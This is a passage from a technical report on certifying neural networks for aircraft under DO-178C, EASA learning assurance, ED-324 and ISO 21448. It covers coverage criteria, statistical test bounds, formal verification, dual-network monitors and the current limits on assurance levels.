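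An applicant could still propose a neuron coverage criterion as an alternative means of compliance. The lack of an agreed percentage would not necessarily rule it out, since the objective for data and control coupling has none either. The applicant would have more difficulty explaining what an uncovered neuron means and what the developer should do about it. Until someone can explain that, a developer can use these criteria to find extra tests but would still need other evidence about unintended behaviour.

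## Unintended behaviour and the evidence offered in place of coverage

Code coverage and neuron coverage show little about what a model has learned, so regulators and standards bodies have turned to other evidence: control of the data and training, statistical tests, safety arguments and mathematical proofs. All of these can give an authority useful information about a neural network, but they don't necessarily reveal unintended behaviour.

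### Two meanings of the term

In the usual sense, unintended behaviour is anything the finished component does that no requirement asked for. The FAA has used the term differently in its meetings with industry. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report, it counts a model's output as intended behaviour if the input lies within the ODD and as unintended behaviour if the input lies outside it. The two senses disagree about some of the errors a runway sign reader could make:

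| What the sign reader does | Usual sense | FAA's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a sign correctly in fog at 12 metres | Intended | Intended |
| Misreads a sign at 12 metres because the ground behind it is white with snow | Unintended | Intended, with an error |
| Gives an answer for a sign 40 metres away, beyond its ODD | Unintended | Unintended |

The FAA's definition is practical because an engineer can apply it by looking only at the input. A filter in front of the network can reject inputs from outside the ODD, as the helicopter weight estimator's does, without anyone needing to know what the network would have done with them. But the filter would let the snowy image through, because the sign reader's ODD includes snow. The misreading would then count, under the FAA's definition, towards an error rate that the developer must measure and keep low, whereas DO-178C's reasoning makes it a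 sign that the network has learned something nobody specified, and someone should find out what. From here on, the term has its usual sense.

### Learning assurance

EASA's main proposal is learning assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show that the errors in a learning process have been found and corrected, so that the component meets its requirements and has enough generalisation and robustness. Generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. Robustness means continuing to perform well when inputs are noisy or conditions are unfavourable. EASA set out its expectations in concept papers in 2021 and 2024 to guide applicants until formal rules exist.

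Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the system requirements to the code and back up through the tests. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the learned component, including its ODD and the accuracy it needs.
2. They collect, label and check the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
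3. They train candidate models and use the validation data to choose one.
4. They verify the chosen model on the test data.
5. They convert it into software for the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They integrate the software and test it against the system requirements.

The first four steps form one V and the last two belong to the other. EASA attaches numbered objectives to this work. Bezzecchi and colleagues single out these:

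| Objective | What EASA expects of the applicant |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define what makes the data good enough (complete, accurate, correctly labelled) and verify the data against it |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and apply them to independent data that reflect the operating conditions |
| LM-03 | Identify the training hardware and software, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them |
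| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on generalisation |
| LM-06 | Document every change between the trained model and the version on the aircraft, and show that none degrades its behaviour |

Applicants largely decide how to meet these objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), states that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use, and therefore proposes its own set of processes.

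The data objectives can expose some causes of unintended behaviour. If the records for the helicopter weight estimator understated the payload on some flights, a check against the loading documents could reveal the error before training began. A similar check could have caught the nines that Pei and colleagues deliberately labelled as ones. But a reviewer who checks labels has no reason to notice that every sign in the collection stands on green grass, because all of those labels are correct. EASA's 2024 concept paper lists the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges for learned components, but none of the objectives in the table requires anyone to search for such behaviour.

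EASA's separate expectations about explainability come closer. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. If a heatmap highlighted the grass, an engineer would discover an unsuspected habit, much as an uncovered branch can reveal a forgotten function. But each heatmap explains only one image. There is no agreed way to decide how many are enough, and an engineer can misread a vague one.

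### ED-324 and the European rules

EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the standard intended to put learning assurance into practice, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It introduces the ML constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need, assured as a single unit. For the sign reader, the constituent would include the code that resizes the camera image as well as the network. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or form part of just one.

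Developers would write requirements for the constituent, manage its data, design and train its models, and verify the results. They would then develop the code under DO-178C as it stands. The first issue covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, and excludes uses above level C. The committee calls its approach performance-based because, in its view, safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. It also aims to limit unintended behaviour, but at the level of the whole system.

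The standard is late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion document with worked use cases has a target date of June 2027.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal, which covers systems that assist people or work with them, as a response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses. A second proposal will apply the framework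 to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a third issue of its concept paper for comment. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate with no person present.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was mainly worried about whether ED-324 would be ready in time to support its rulemaking. For now, an applicant in Europe has to agree the evidence with EASA project by project, using the objectives in the concept papers.

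### Coverage of the operating conditions

Objectives for data quality require some way to tell whether a dataset is complete. The usual method is to divide the ODD into cells and count how many contain data. Take the sign reader's ODD, and suppose the team divides it as follows:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Airport | 3 |
| Time of day | 4 |
| Weather (fair, rain, snow, fog) | 4 |
| Distance to the sign, in one-metre bands | 6 |
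| Height of the camera | 3 |
| Sideways position, in one-metre bands | 4 |

This gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 3,456 cells. If the team wants at least m images in each,

ODD coverage = (number of cells with at least m images) / (number of cells)

Filling every cell may be too expensive, especially with real photographs. A weaker measure requires each pair of values, such as fog and 15 metres, to occur together in at least one image. There are only 237 such pairs, and each image covers 15, but the team still needs at least 24 images because distance and weather alone have 24 combinations.

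A gap in this kind of coverage is much easier to interpret than an inactive neuron. If the cell for fog at dusk in San Francisco is empty, the team knows which picture is missing and can take it or change the ODD. The cells also come from the requirements, as DO-178C expects of tests.

For the same reason, ODD coverage cannot replace structural coverage. An empty cell reveals an untested requirement but not an unspecified function. A dataset can fill all 3,456 cells with signs on green grass, and a network's dependence on the grass can still go undetected. Adding "background" as a seventh parameter may leave half the new cells empty and expose the problem, but someone must first think that the background might matter.

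Completeness can also conflict with representativeness, which requires conditions to appear in the data in the same proportions as in service. Fog is rare at many airports, so a representative dataset would contain too little of it to be complete. The distinction matters when a developer wants to use test results to estimate how often the network will be wrong. EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to EASA (2026), it addressed data completeness and representativeness, generalisation, and robustness.

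### What 10,000 test images can show

Suppose a frozen network is wrong on an unknown share p of the images it will meet in service. A team tests it on n images drawn independently from the same source and finds that it is wrong on a share p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test makes the network look better than it is by ε or more:

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the team sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for ε:

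ε = √(ln 20 / 2n)

With n = 10,000, ε is 0.012. If the network misread 2% of the test images, the team can be 95% confident that its true error rate is no more than about 3.2%. (A two-sided margin is slightly wider, at 1.4 percentage points.) The margin does not depend on the network's size or training. But it shrinks slowly as the test set grows, and reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million images.

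The inequality limits how often unintended behaviour can cause errors, as long as the images in service resemble those in the test. It does not identify the behaviour, and a serious fault can fit within the margin. Suppose the network misreads every sign when snow and low sun occur together, and these conditions occur in 0.5% of service images. About 50 such images would appear in the test and add half a percentage point to the measured error rate. The total alone would give no reason to suspect this fault.

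Examining each cell separately does not solve this with the same data, because 10,000 images spread over 3,456 cells average about three per cell. For n = 3, the formula gives a margin of 71 percentage points.

The assumption of independence often fails too. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera image. Its 26,396 test images come from a simulated camera that took one picture a second on a single runway, and consecutive pictures look much alike. The margin would be 0.75 points if the images were independent, but 2.4 points if only one in ten added new information. Images from that runway, however many there were, would not support a claim about another runway.

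The network must also be fixed before the test. If a team tries M networks on the same images and keeps the best, one of them may have been lucky, so the bound has to hold for all M at once:

ε = √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n)

For 20 candidates and 10,000 images, the margin rises from 1.2 to 1.7 points. The same formula gives a simple generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network can be in service than on its training data. Training in effect chooses from every possible setting of the weights, so M is the number of settings. The runway network is tiny, with 128 inputs, layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, two outputs and 2,290 weights in all. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power 73,280 possible settings. With 179,327 training images, the formula gives a margin of 38 percentage points, much wider than the margin from the smaller set of test images. A network with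 ten million weights would need about 110 million training images to bring the margin below 100 points.

Researchers have derived sharper bounds than this one, but any bound that allows for everything a large network could have learned tends to be too loose to use. EASA has studied the problem twice, first in CoDANN, a project with the company Daedalean on a camera system for guiding landings, and then in MLEAP. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe MLEAP as a search for practical ways to demonstrate the bounds that objective LM-04 calls for, so EASA set the objective before it had a settled method of meeting it. They expect applicants to combine theory with extensive testing on varied and difficult data. In practice, applicants will probably rely mostly on the testing.

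### Testing the finished model

The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates on how people develop a model and pays too little attention to the model that goes on the aircraft. Its alternative is a list of six characteristics. Applicants would write requirements in terms of these for each system, then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them:

- Precision: how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data used to build it.
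- Behaviour: what the model outputs, both inside and outside its ODD.
- Expected error: a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- Level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Data completeness: whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

EASA starts from nearly the opposite position. In its 2026 paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA argues that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it.

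The FAA's position has some merit. DO-178C is also largely about process, but structural coverage is one of the places where it requires a measurement of the actual program. If that measurement becomes uninformative and only process evidence replaces it, less of the assurance case concerns the program itself. However, three of the six characteristics depend on the quality of the data, which is a matter of process. If the helicopter records understate the payload, a network that reproduces them will score well on precision. According to the FAA's description of data completeness, the data even define the intended behaviour, which leaves no separate standard for judging the records wrong.

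The runway network shows how an overall figure can hide a weakness. Paul and colleagues report the following losses for a version trained on images from all four lighting conditions, where a lower loss is better:

| Test images | Loss |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The average over all the test images is 6.4, which is not representative of any of the four conditions. The network's estimates are far worse at night, and a requirement on the average would not reveal this. In this case, the team knew to divide the results by lighting.

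Sensitivity is the most promising of the six for finding unintended behaviour. A tester could take photographs of signs and replace only the grass behind them with snow or concrete. If the network's answers changed, the tester would have found a dependence on the background that no requirement mentions, without needing new photographs. Someone still has to choose which changes to try, and a tester who tried only noise and blur would miss this dependence.

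### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are also considering a more radical alternative, which would replace a fixed list of objectives with an argument that the product has three Overarching Properties. Paul and colleagues quote their definitions from a 2019 report by Holloway. In plainer words:

- Intent: the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
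- Correctness: the product does what the requirements describe, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity addresses almost the same concern as structural coverage but is more permissive. Under DO-178C, developers remove extraneous code, whereas innocuity allows them to leave it in if it does no harm. This suits neural networks, because developers cannot delete an unwanted behaviour from the weights as they would delete a branch from source code.

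Paul and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, did a study for the FAA that tested the approach on an imaginary system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They assumed level A to make the case demanding. The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. For each camera, a filter removes abnormal images and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. The flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and steers the aircraft.

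For conventional software, an engineer could argue for innocuity by listing the parts that no requirement calls for and showing that each is harmless. Paul and colleagues accept that this is not generally possible for a network, since people cannot identify its parts and trace them to requirements. They argue from the effects instead:

1. A safety assessment identifies every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
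2. Requirements on the component, or on the systems that use its output, mitigate each of these.
3. Therefore no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

The conclusion follows only if the list in step 1 is complete. In a footnote, they concede that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real environments, and they do not present their own list as exhaustive. The same limit applies to their requirement that the network's training data include every "known" variation in the input that could affect the output, other than deliberate attacks.

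The argument is stronger than this suggests, because an entry on the list can be very broad. Paul and colleagues count any behaviour of the network that could lead to a higher-level failure, including a wrong answer to an ordinary image. They require the flight management system to announce a failure if the three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. If the network behind the right-wing camera has learned to follow a line of rubber marks instead of the centreline, and the other two have not, the system can detect the disagreement even if nobody had thought of rubber marks. Innocuity can therefore limit the effects of unintended behaviour that nobody has found.

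How well the three-camera arrangement works depends on its three networks making different mistakes. If the developers trained all three on the same images, the networks may well have learned the same unintended behaviour and would then give the same wrong answer. Paul and colleagues offer the three cameras as a simple illustration, not a finished design. They also leave open how to define an abnormal image for the filter, how to assign a failure probability to a network, and how to test whether a dataset is representative. They mention a study in which Späth and Daw look directly for unintended behaviour by analysing points that fall within the operating conditions but are missing from the data.

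### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Testing checks a network only on the images used, but formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a given range. The developer specifies a set of inputs X and a property P that the output should have. A program then searches for an input in X whose output violates P. If it finds one, the developer can examine that counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that P holds for every input in X.

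The search is possible because each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once the program has fixed which neurons are on, the network is a weighted sum, and standard methods for linear equations and inequalities can determine whether a violation exists with that pattern. There are too many on-off patterns to check one by one, so the program tries to rule out large groups of them at once. The time needed can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

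The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers replaced a very large table of advice with 45 small networks. Each has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used the program Reluplex to check properties of these networks. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated range, which no set of tests could do.

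Engineers later applied Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found a case in which it failed to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. Ordinary tests might have missed this unintended behaviour. The engineers could find it because someone had written down that the aircraft should turn away.

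The small network that calculates the distance between two numbers shows what happens when nobody writes down the right property. In its faulty "doubling" version, the two neurons compute x₁ − 2x₂ and x₂ − 2x₁. An engineer might reasonably require four things of a distance, for inputs of zero or more:

| Property | Doubling network |
|---|---|
| The output is never negative | Proved |
| Swapping the inputs does not change the output | Proved |
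| Equal inputs give zero | Proved |
| Adding the same amount to both inputs does not change the output | Violated: (1, 0) gives 1, but (2, 1) gives 0 |

An engineer who stopped after three properties would have three valid proofs about a network that still gives 3 instead of 4 for the input (5, 1). NASA (2024) describes a tool, Prophecy, that partly reverses the procedure by examining a trained network and inferring rules of the form "whenever these neurons are on and those are off, the output has property P". These rules can show when P holds, but a person still has to supply P.

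Images add another difficulty. "Close, directly ahead and approaching" is easy to express as ranges of five numbers, but nobody can write a formula that picks out every picture of a holding-position sign in fog. Properties of image networks therefore usually describe small changes to one particular picture x:

if no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε, then |F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ δ

where F(x) is the network's output. This proves robustness around one picture and leaves open what the network does with the next one. Changing green grass to snow alters the pixels by far more than any ε for which such a proof is likely to succeed.

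Size is also a serious obstacle. The runway network's creators drastically simplified its input so that they could analyse it with Marabou. Paul and colleagues describe how they cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, reduced each picture to 128 by 256 grey pixels, divided it into 128 squares, and kept one number per square, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. The resulting network has 32 neurons between its inputs and outputs, compared with 94,059 in ResNet-50. A proof about it would cover every possible set of 128 brightness values, but most such sets match no view of a runway, and very different scenes can produce the same set.

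## The assurance levels open to neural networks so far

Developers do not have to wait for a substitute for structural coverage before putting a neural network on an aircraft. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, and at level C developers can surround the network with other components that limit the harm it can do. The best-documented projects have taken one of these routes. EASA and the group drafting ED-324 currently rule out neural networks above level C.

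### A cruise-altitude adviser at level D

Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network. The function needs only level D because the pilot can ignore the suggestion. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins chose the function as a low-criticality trial. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that "the goal was to test the certification path itself", which took more than a year of work with the FAA.

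The FAA handled the case through an issue paper, a document it uses to resolve a new certification question for a particular project. Collins began by submitting a white paper that covered:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its ODD
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

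The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the approved issue paper records it. The agreement applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax any requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that developers can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes. Cofer, one of the three authors, works at Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account. The case supports their conclusion for level D but provides no evidence about structural coverage. Level D does not require structural coverage, so the FAA never had to decide how much assurance full coverage of a network's inference code provides.

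The function was also unusually easy to test. Unlike reading a sign in fog, it has a conventional algorithm, so a developer can in principle calculate the right altitude for any input and compare it with the network's output.

### The sign reader at level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built the version of the runway sign reader that only informs the pilot, and describe it in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. Its network draws a box around each sign in a 128-by-128-pixel image and classifies the sign as a mandatory instruction sign (red) or an information sign (yellow). Conventional character-recognition software then reads the text inside the box. The network must correctly detect more than 95% of the signs in the test images. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the network's box overlaps the true one by more than half.

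The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so it generated about 1,000 with a flight simulator, selected 500 for the final dataset and kept 30% of those for testing. It added about 50 real frames from online videos of taxiing aircraft. Further tests used poor light, poor visibility and non-sign objects with text. At first the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The team reviewed the failures, found too few training images for some conditions and badly placed boxes in some labels, and corrected both. The final network scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

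Dmitriev and colleagues list 11 development and verification objectives for level D and conclude that their workflow can meet them all. They demonstrated most of these through tests and reviews. They set three aside because conventional methods apply: defining the software architecture, loading the program onto the aircraft's computer, and checking that it is compatible with that computer. The network ran only on a PC. Their work is a sound argument that level D is achievable, but they did not complete a certification.

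The 99% score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used failures on the test images to decide what to change, so the final score is not an independent measurement. There were also very few real images. A network that misread one real sign in 20 would still have an 8% chance of reading 50 in a row correctly (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that they meant the real images to demonstrate the method, not as a full test. But DO-178C does not specify how many samples a statistical requirement needs, so a project could meet the level D objectives with a test this small unless the authority objected.

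Later work has often stayed at this level. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, assess a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. They score each part of the work, from data preparation to configuration management, and combine the scores into a weighted total out of 100, where 90 or more counts as "optimal assurance". A good score for documentation can therefore offset a poor one for the data, whereas DO-178C requires an applicant to meet each objective separately.

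### Two networks and a monitor at level C

The version of the sign reader that warns the crew or applies the brakes needs level C, where statement coverage becomes an objective. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, proposed to deal with this through architectural mitigation, arranging a system's components so that the failure of one does not cause the whole system to fail. Dmitriev and colleagues built the system in a 2023 study and analysed 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They report meeting 14 directly, covering four by testing the trained model instead of the program on the aircraft, and justifying five by the architecture.

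Their detailed analysis gives the architecture as the justification for only four:

| Objective | Why the network cannot meet it directly |
|---|---|
| Identify derived low-level requirements and pass them to the safety assessment | Nobody can tell which parts of a trained model are derived |
| Trace low-level requirements to high-level requirements | Nobody can trace the weights to functions |
| Test coverage of low-level requirements | No relevant coverage measure exists for the model |
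| Statement coverage | Coverage of the network's code is not representative |

The fifth is probably the objective for data and control coupling, which they say conventional analysis could meet but which they did not examine.

The team did not measure statement coverage. An authority would still have good reason to ask for it, because it can expose untested code around the network. In their level D study, Dmitriev and colleagues had listed neuron coverage as one possible remedy for higher levels, but for level C they relied on a second network instead.

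The system works as follows:

1. Two different networks receive the camera image. The first is the YOLO network from the level D study. The second, a Faster R-CNN, works in two stages: it proposes regions that might contain a sign and then classifies them.
2. Each network returns the class of the sign and a box showing where it is.
3. A conventional program, the safety monitor, checks whether the two classes are the same and measures how well the boxes agree.
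4. If the classes match and the boxes agree well enough, the monitor passes on the YOLO network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

The monitor measures the agreement between the boxes by their intersection over union:

IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box)

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. The monitor requires at least 0.32, which is lenient. Two boxes of the same size score 0.33 and pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width. The team chose this threshold so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time, and did not base it on how large a position error would be dangerous.

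The safety argument is that one faulty network cannot mislead the crew, because its output will differ from the other network's. On this basis, Dmitriev and colleagues assign level D to each network while the system as a whole keeps level C, so statement coverage no longer applies to the networks. Coverage is meant to help people find functions that nobody requested. The architecture does not help find such a function, but it limits the function's effects if only one of the networks has learned it.

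### When both networks are wrong

The monitor has no access to the right answer and can only check whether the networks agree. Suppose the camera sees a red holding-position sign:

| First network | Second network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red sign | Red sign | Correct answer passed on |
| Red sign | Yellow sign | Output marked invalid |
| Red sign | No sign | Output marked invalid |
| Yellow sign | Yellow sign | Wrong answer passed on |
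| No sign | No sign | Nothing reported |

The last two rows assume that any boxes overlap enough. With only two classes, two networks that both find the sign and misclassify it must give the same wrong answer, so the monitor can catch the error only if their boxes are far apart.

The arrangement also protects better against false reports than against missed signs. If either network misses the holding-position sign, the crew gets no valid warning. A missing warning may be the more dangerous failure for a system meant to stop an aircraft from crossing without clearance. The invalid flag helps if it alerts the crew, but it isn't raised when both networks miss the sign, because their outputs agree. The camera takes at least ten pictures a second, so the networks may find the sign in a later picture. This is less likely if the weather or the background caused the miss, because these change little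 between pictures.

How often both networks fail together depends on whether they find the same images difficult. Suppose 1% of images are difficult, perhaps because the sun is low, and each network misses the sign in half of these and in no others. Each network then has an error rate of 0.5%. If the errors were independent, both would miss the sign in

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

of all images, or one in 40,000. But every error falls within the same 1% of images, so the true share is

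0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or one in 400. The joint failure is 100 times more common than the simple multiplication suggests, even though neither network influences the other.

To reduce this risk, Dmitriev and colleagues require different network designs, programming languages and computer hardware, separate data for training and testing, and different people to build and verify each network. They generated the images for the two networks with different flight simulators and kept them in separate repositories. This is considerably better than training both networks on the same images.

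Some common causes of failure remain. One camera supplies both networks, and both sets of images follow the same data requirements, which cover the same three airports and four types of weather. If the requirements omit something, such as faded paint, both sets may lack it. Conditions that are included can still be rare. Only 48 of the 552 images in the collection that the study tabulates show snow.

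The study measured how closely the two networks' boxes agreed, with an average IoU of 0.66, and presents the spread as consistent with the networks being dissimilar. It did not measure how often they fail on the same image. Two networks can draw slightly different boxes around every sign they find and still miss the same signs. The second network also had an average precision of 100% on its test images, so there were few errors, if any, from which to estimate a joint failure rate.

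### The present ceilings

Even if the networks did fail independently, EASA might not accept level D for each of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not let developers lower a learned component's level simply because it is part of a larger, more critical system. The component must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. An applicant could reply that the sign reader's reduction has a more specific basis, since it relies on a second network and a monitor. But if EASA applied its policy strictly, each network would need level C, and the question of statement coverage would arise again.

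Above level C, an applicant currently has no agreed route. EASA will initially accept only constituents that contain no level A or B items, an item being a single piece of software or hardware with its own assurance level. ED-324's first issue has a similar limit. SAE International and EUROCAE state that developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for more than level C. Putting these limits beside the coverage objectives shows where neural networks stand:

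| Level | Code coverage required | Position of neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | FAA accepted a means of compliance for the Collins function |
| C | Statement coverage | Within the limits of EASA and the ED-324 draft |
| B | Statement and decision coverage | Outside both limits |
| A | Statement and decision coverage, and MC/DC | Outside both limits |

The sharpest conflict with DO-178C therefore arises at assurance levels for which developers may not submit neural networks to EASA. DO-178C relies on stricter coverage to give more confidence as the possible harm increases, but full coverage of a network's code shows equally little about its weights at every level.

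EASA says it set the ceiling because the industry has little operational experience with machine learning and no accepted assurance techniques for it. Starting with less critical functions lets developers and authorities discover mistakes while the consequences are limited. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise describe their limit as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". The FAA also recommends starting with narrow functions, such as level D advisers, and expanding as confidence grows. EASA's proposed rules follow the same approach. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying the framework "deliberately sets boundaries", including an initial limit on criticality.

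AIA, the trade association of the American aerospace industry, argues that systems performing equivalent functions should face the same safety requirements whether or not they use machine learning. On that view, a limit on assurance level that applies only to neural networks targets a technique instead of a risk. EASA reasonably answers that equal requirements call for equally good evidence. A conventional program at level A comes with code that people can read and trace to requirements, and no applicant can yet offer anything comparable for a large network.

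A stronger objection is that the ceiling postpones the problem without generating the evidence needed to solve it. Years of service at level D would show whether networks perform well in advisory roles, but not what could replace structural coverage, because level D does not require it. A good record there would also be weak evidence about level A, where the allowed probability of a failure condition is a million times lower. The functions that developers most want networks for are often more critical than advice on cruising altitude. Evans reports that the aircraft maker Joby Aviation uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. A network that reads signs to guide an aircraft taxiing by itself would need level A or B.

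EASA's limit of Level C is defensible as a temporary measure, and EASA intends to revisit it as assurance techniques improve. Until then, Level C is the most useful level to work on, because it is the highest that EASA will consider and the lowest at which an applicant must address statement coverage.

### EASA's first approvals

In its 2020 roadmap, EASA did not expect to certify a machine-learning system before 2025. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had applied and that EASA expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA was handling the applications through special conditions and certification review items, which let it set requirements for a project before general rules exist. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun warning systems as a possible first application, followed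 by traffic detection.

The runway-overrun system that EASA approved in 2026 does not appear to be the expected milestone. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly calculates during the approach whether the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway. Its algorithms use the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability, and the runway's condition. An engineer can write such a calculation from known physics, and the article does not mention machine learning.

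In September 2026, Ryan reported on cockpit AI systems demonstrated at an EASA conference and on the agency's unfinished rules, but mentioned no approval. No EASA approval of a learned function appears to be public, though the agency may have granted one without announcing it.

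## Functional insufficiency in a learned component

ISO 21448 has no counterpart to EASA's limit on assurance levels. The 2022 edition covers every level of driving automation, including cars that need no driver, and does not restrict learned components to the lower levels. Instead, the manufacturer must find where the function falls short and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This requires a precise definition of falling short.

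### The terms

ISO (2022) defines the terms below in Clause 3. The examples apply them to an emergency braking system with a pedestrian detector.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended functionality | The functionality specified for the whole vehicle | Brake for a pedestrian ahead |
| Insufficiency of specification | A specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it | No requirement mentions people who cross away from crossings |
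| Performance insufficiency | A limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it | The detector often misses dark clothing beyond 40 metres |
| Triggering condition | A specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour | Somebody in dark clothing steps out at night |
| Misuse | Use in a way the manufacturer did not intend, other than deliberate alteration or use meant to cause harm | The driver falls asleep while supposed to be supervising |

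A functional insufficiency is an insufficiency of either specification or performance. Clause 3 of ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour, but it does not define hazardous behaviour. The manufacturer decides where behaviour becomes hazardous, for example by limiting how hard the car may brake for no reason.

ISO 21448 distinguishes two ways in which foreseeable misuse can contribute to an accident. Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car does not stop at a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse without causing the system's error, as when a sleeping driver cannot correct for a person the detector has missed. A system that fails to prevent or detect such misuse also has a functional insufficiency.

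A weakness counts as an insufficiency only if some triggering condition can turn it into hazardous behaviour or an inability to deal with misuse. Until someone has shown this, ISO 21448 calls it a potential insufficiency. If a detector reports shop-window mannequins as people but this never affects braking, the misclassification is unintended but is not an insufficiency. DO-178C is stricter here, because developers have to explain unexercised code whether or not it could do any harm.

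### From triggering condition to harm

ISO connects these terms in a cause-and-effect model. For a missed pedestrian, it works as follows:

1. A triggering condition occurs, such as dark clothing at night.
2. It activates a functional insufficiency in one element of the system, here the detector.
3. The detector's output is wrong. It reports an empty road, which ISO calls an output insufficiency.
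4. By itself or together with errors from other elements, the wrong output leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, which does not brake.
5. Somebody is in the vehicle's path, so the hazard can now cause harm.
6. Neither the driver nor the pedestrian gains enough control of the situation in time, and the car hits the pedestrian.

If the detector's weakness is enough by itself to produce the hazardous behaviour, it is a single-point functional insufficiency. If a radar would normally make up for the missed detection, the hazardous behaviour also requires a weakness in the radar, so the insufficiency is multiple-point. The same weak detector, with identical weights, can therefore be acceptable in one vehicle and unacceptable in another.

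### Clauses 5 to 8

Clause 5 covers specification and design. The manufacturer describes the function, its architecture, its known performance limits and countermeasures. For the detector, this would include the ODD and the distance at which it must find a pedestrian.

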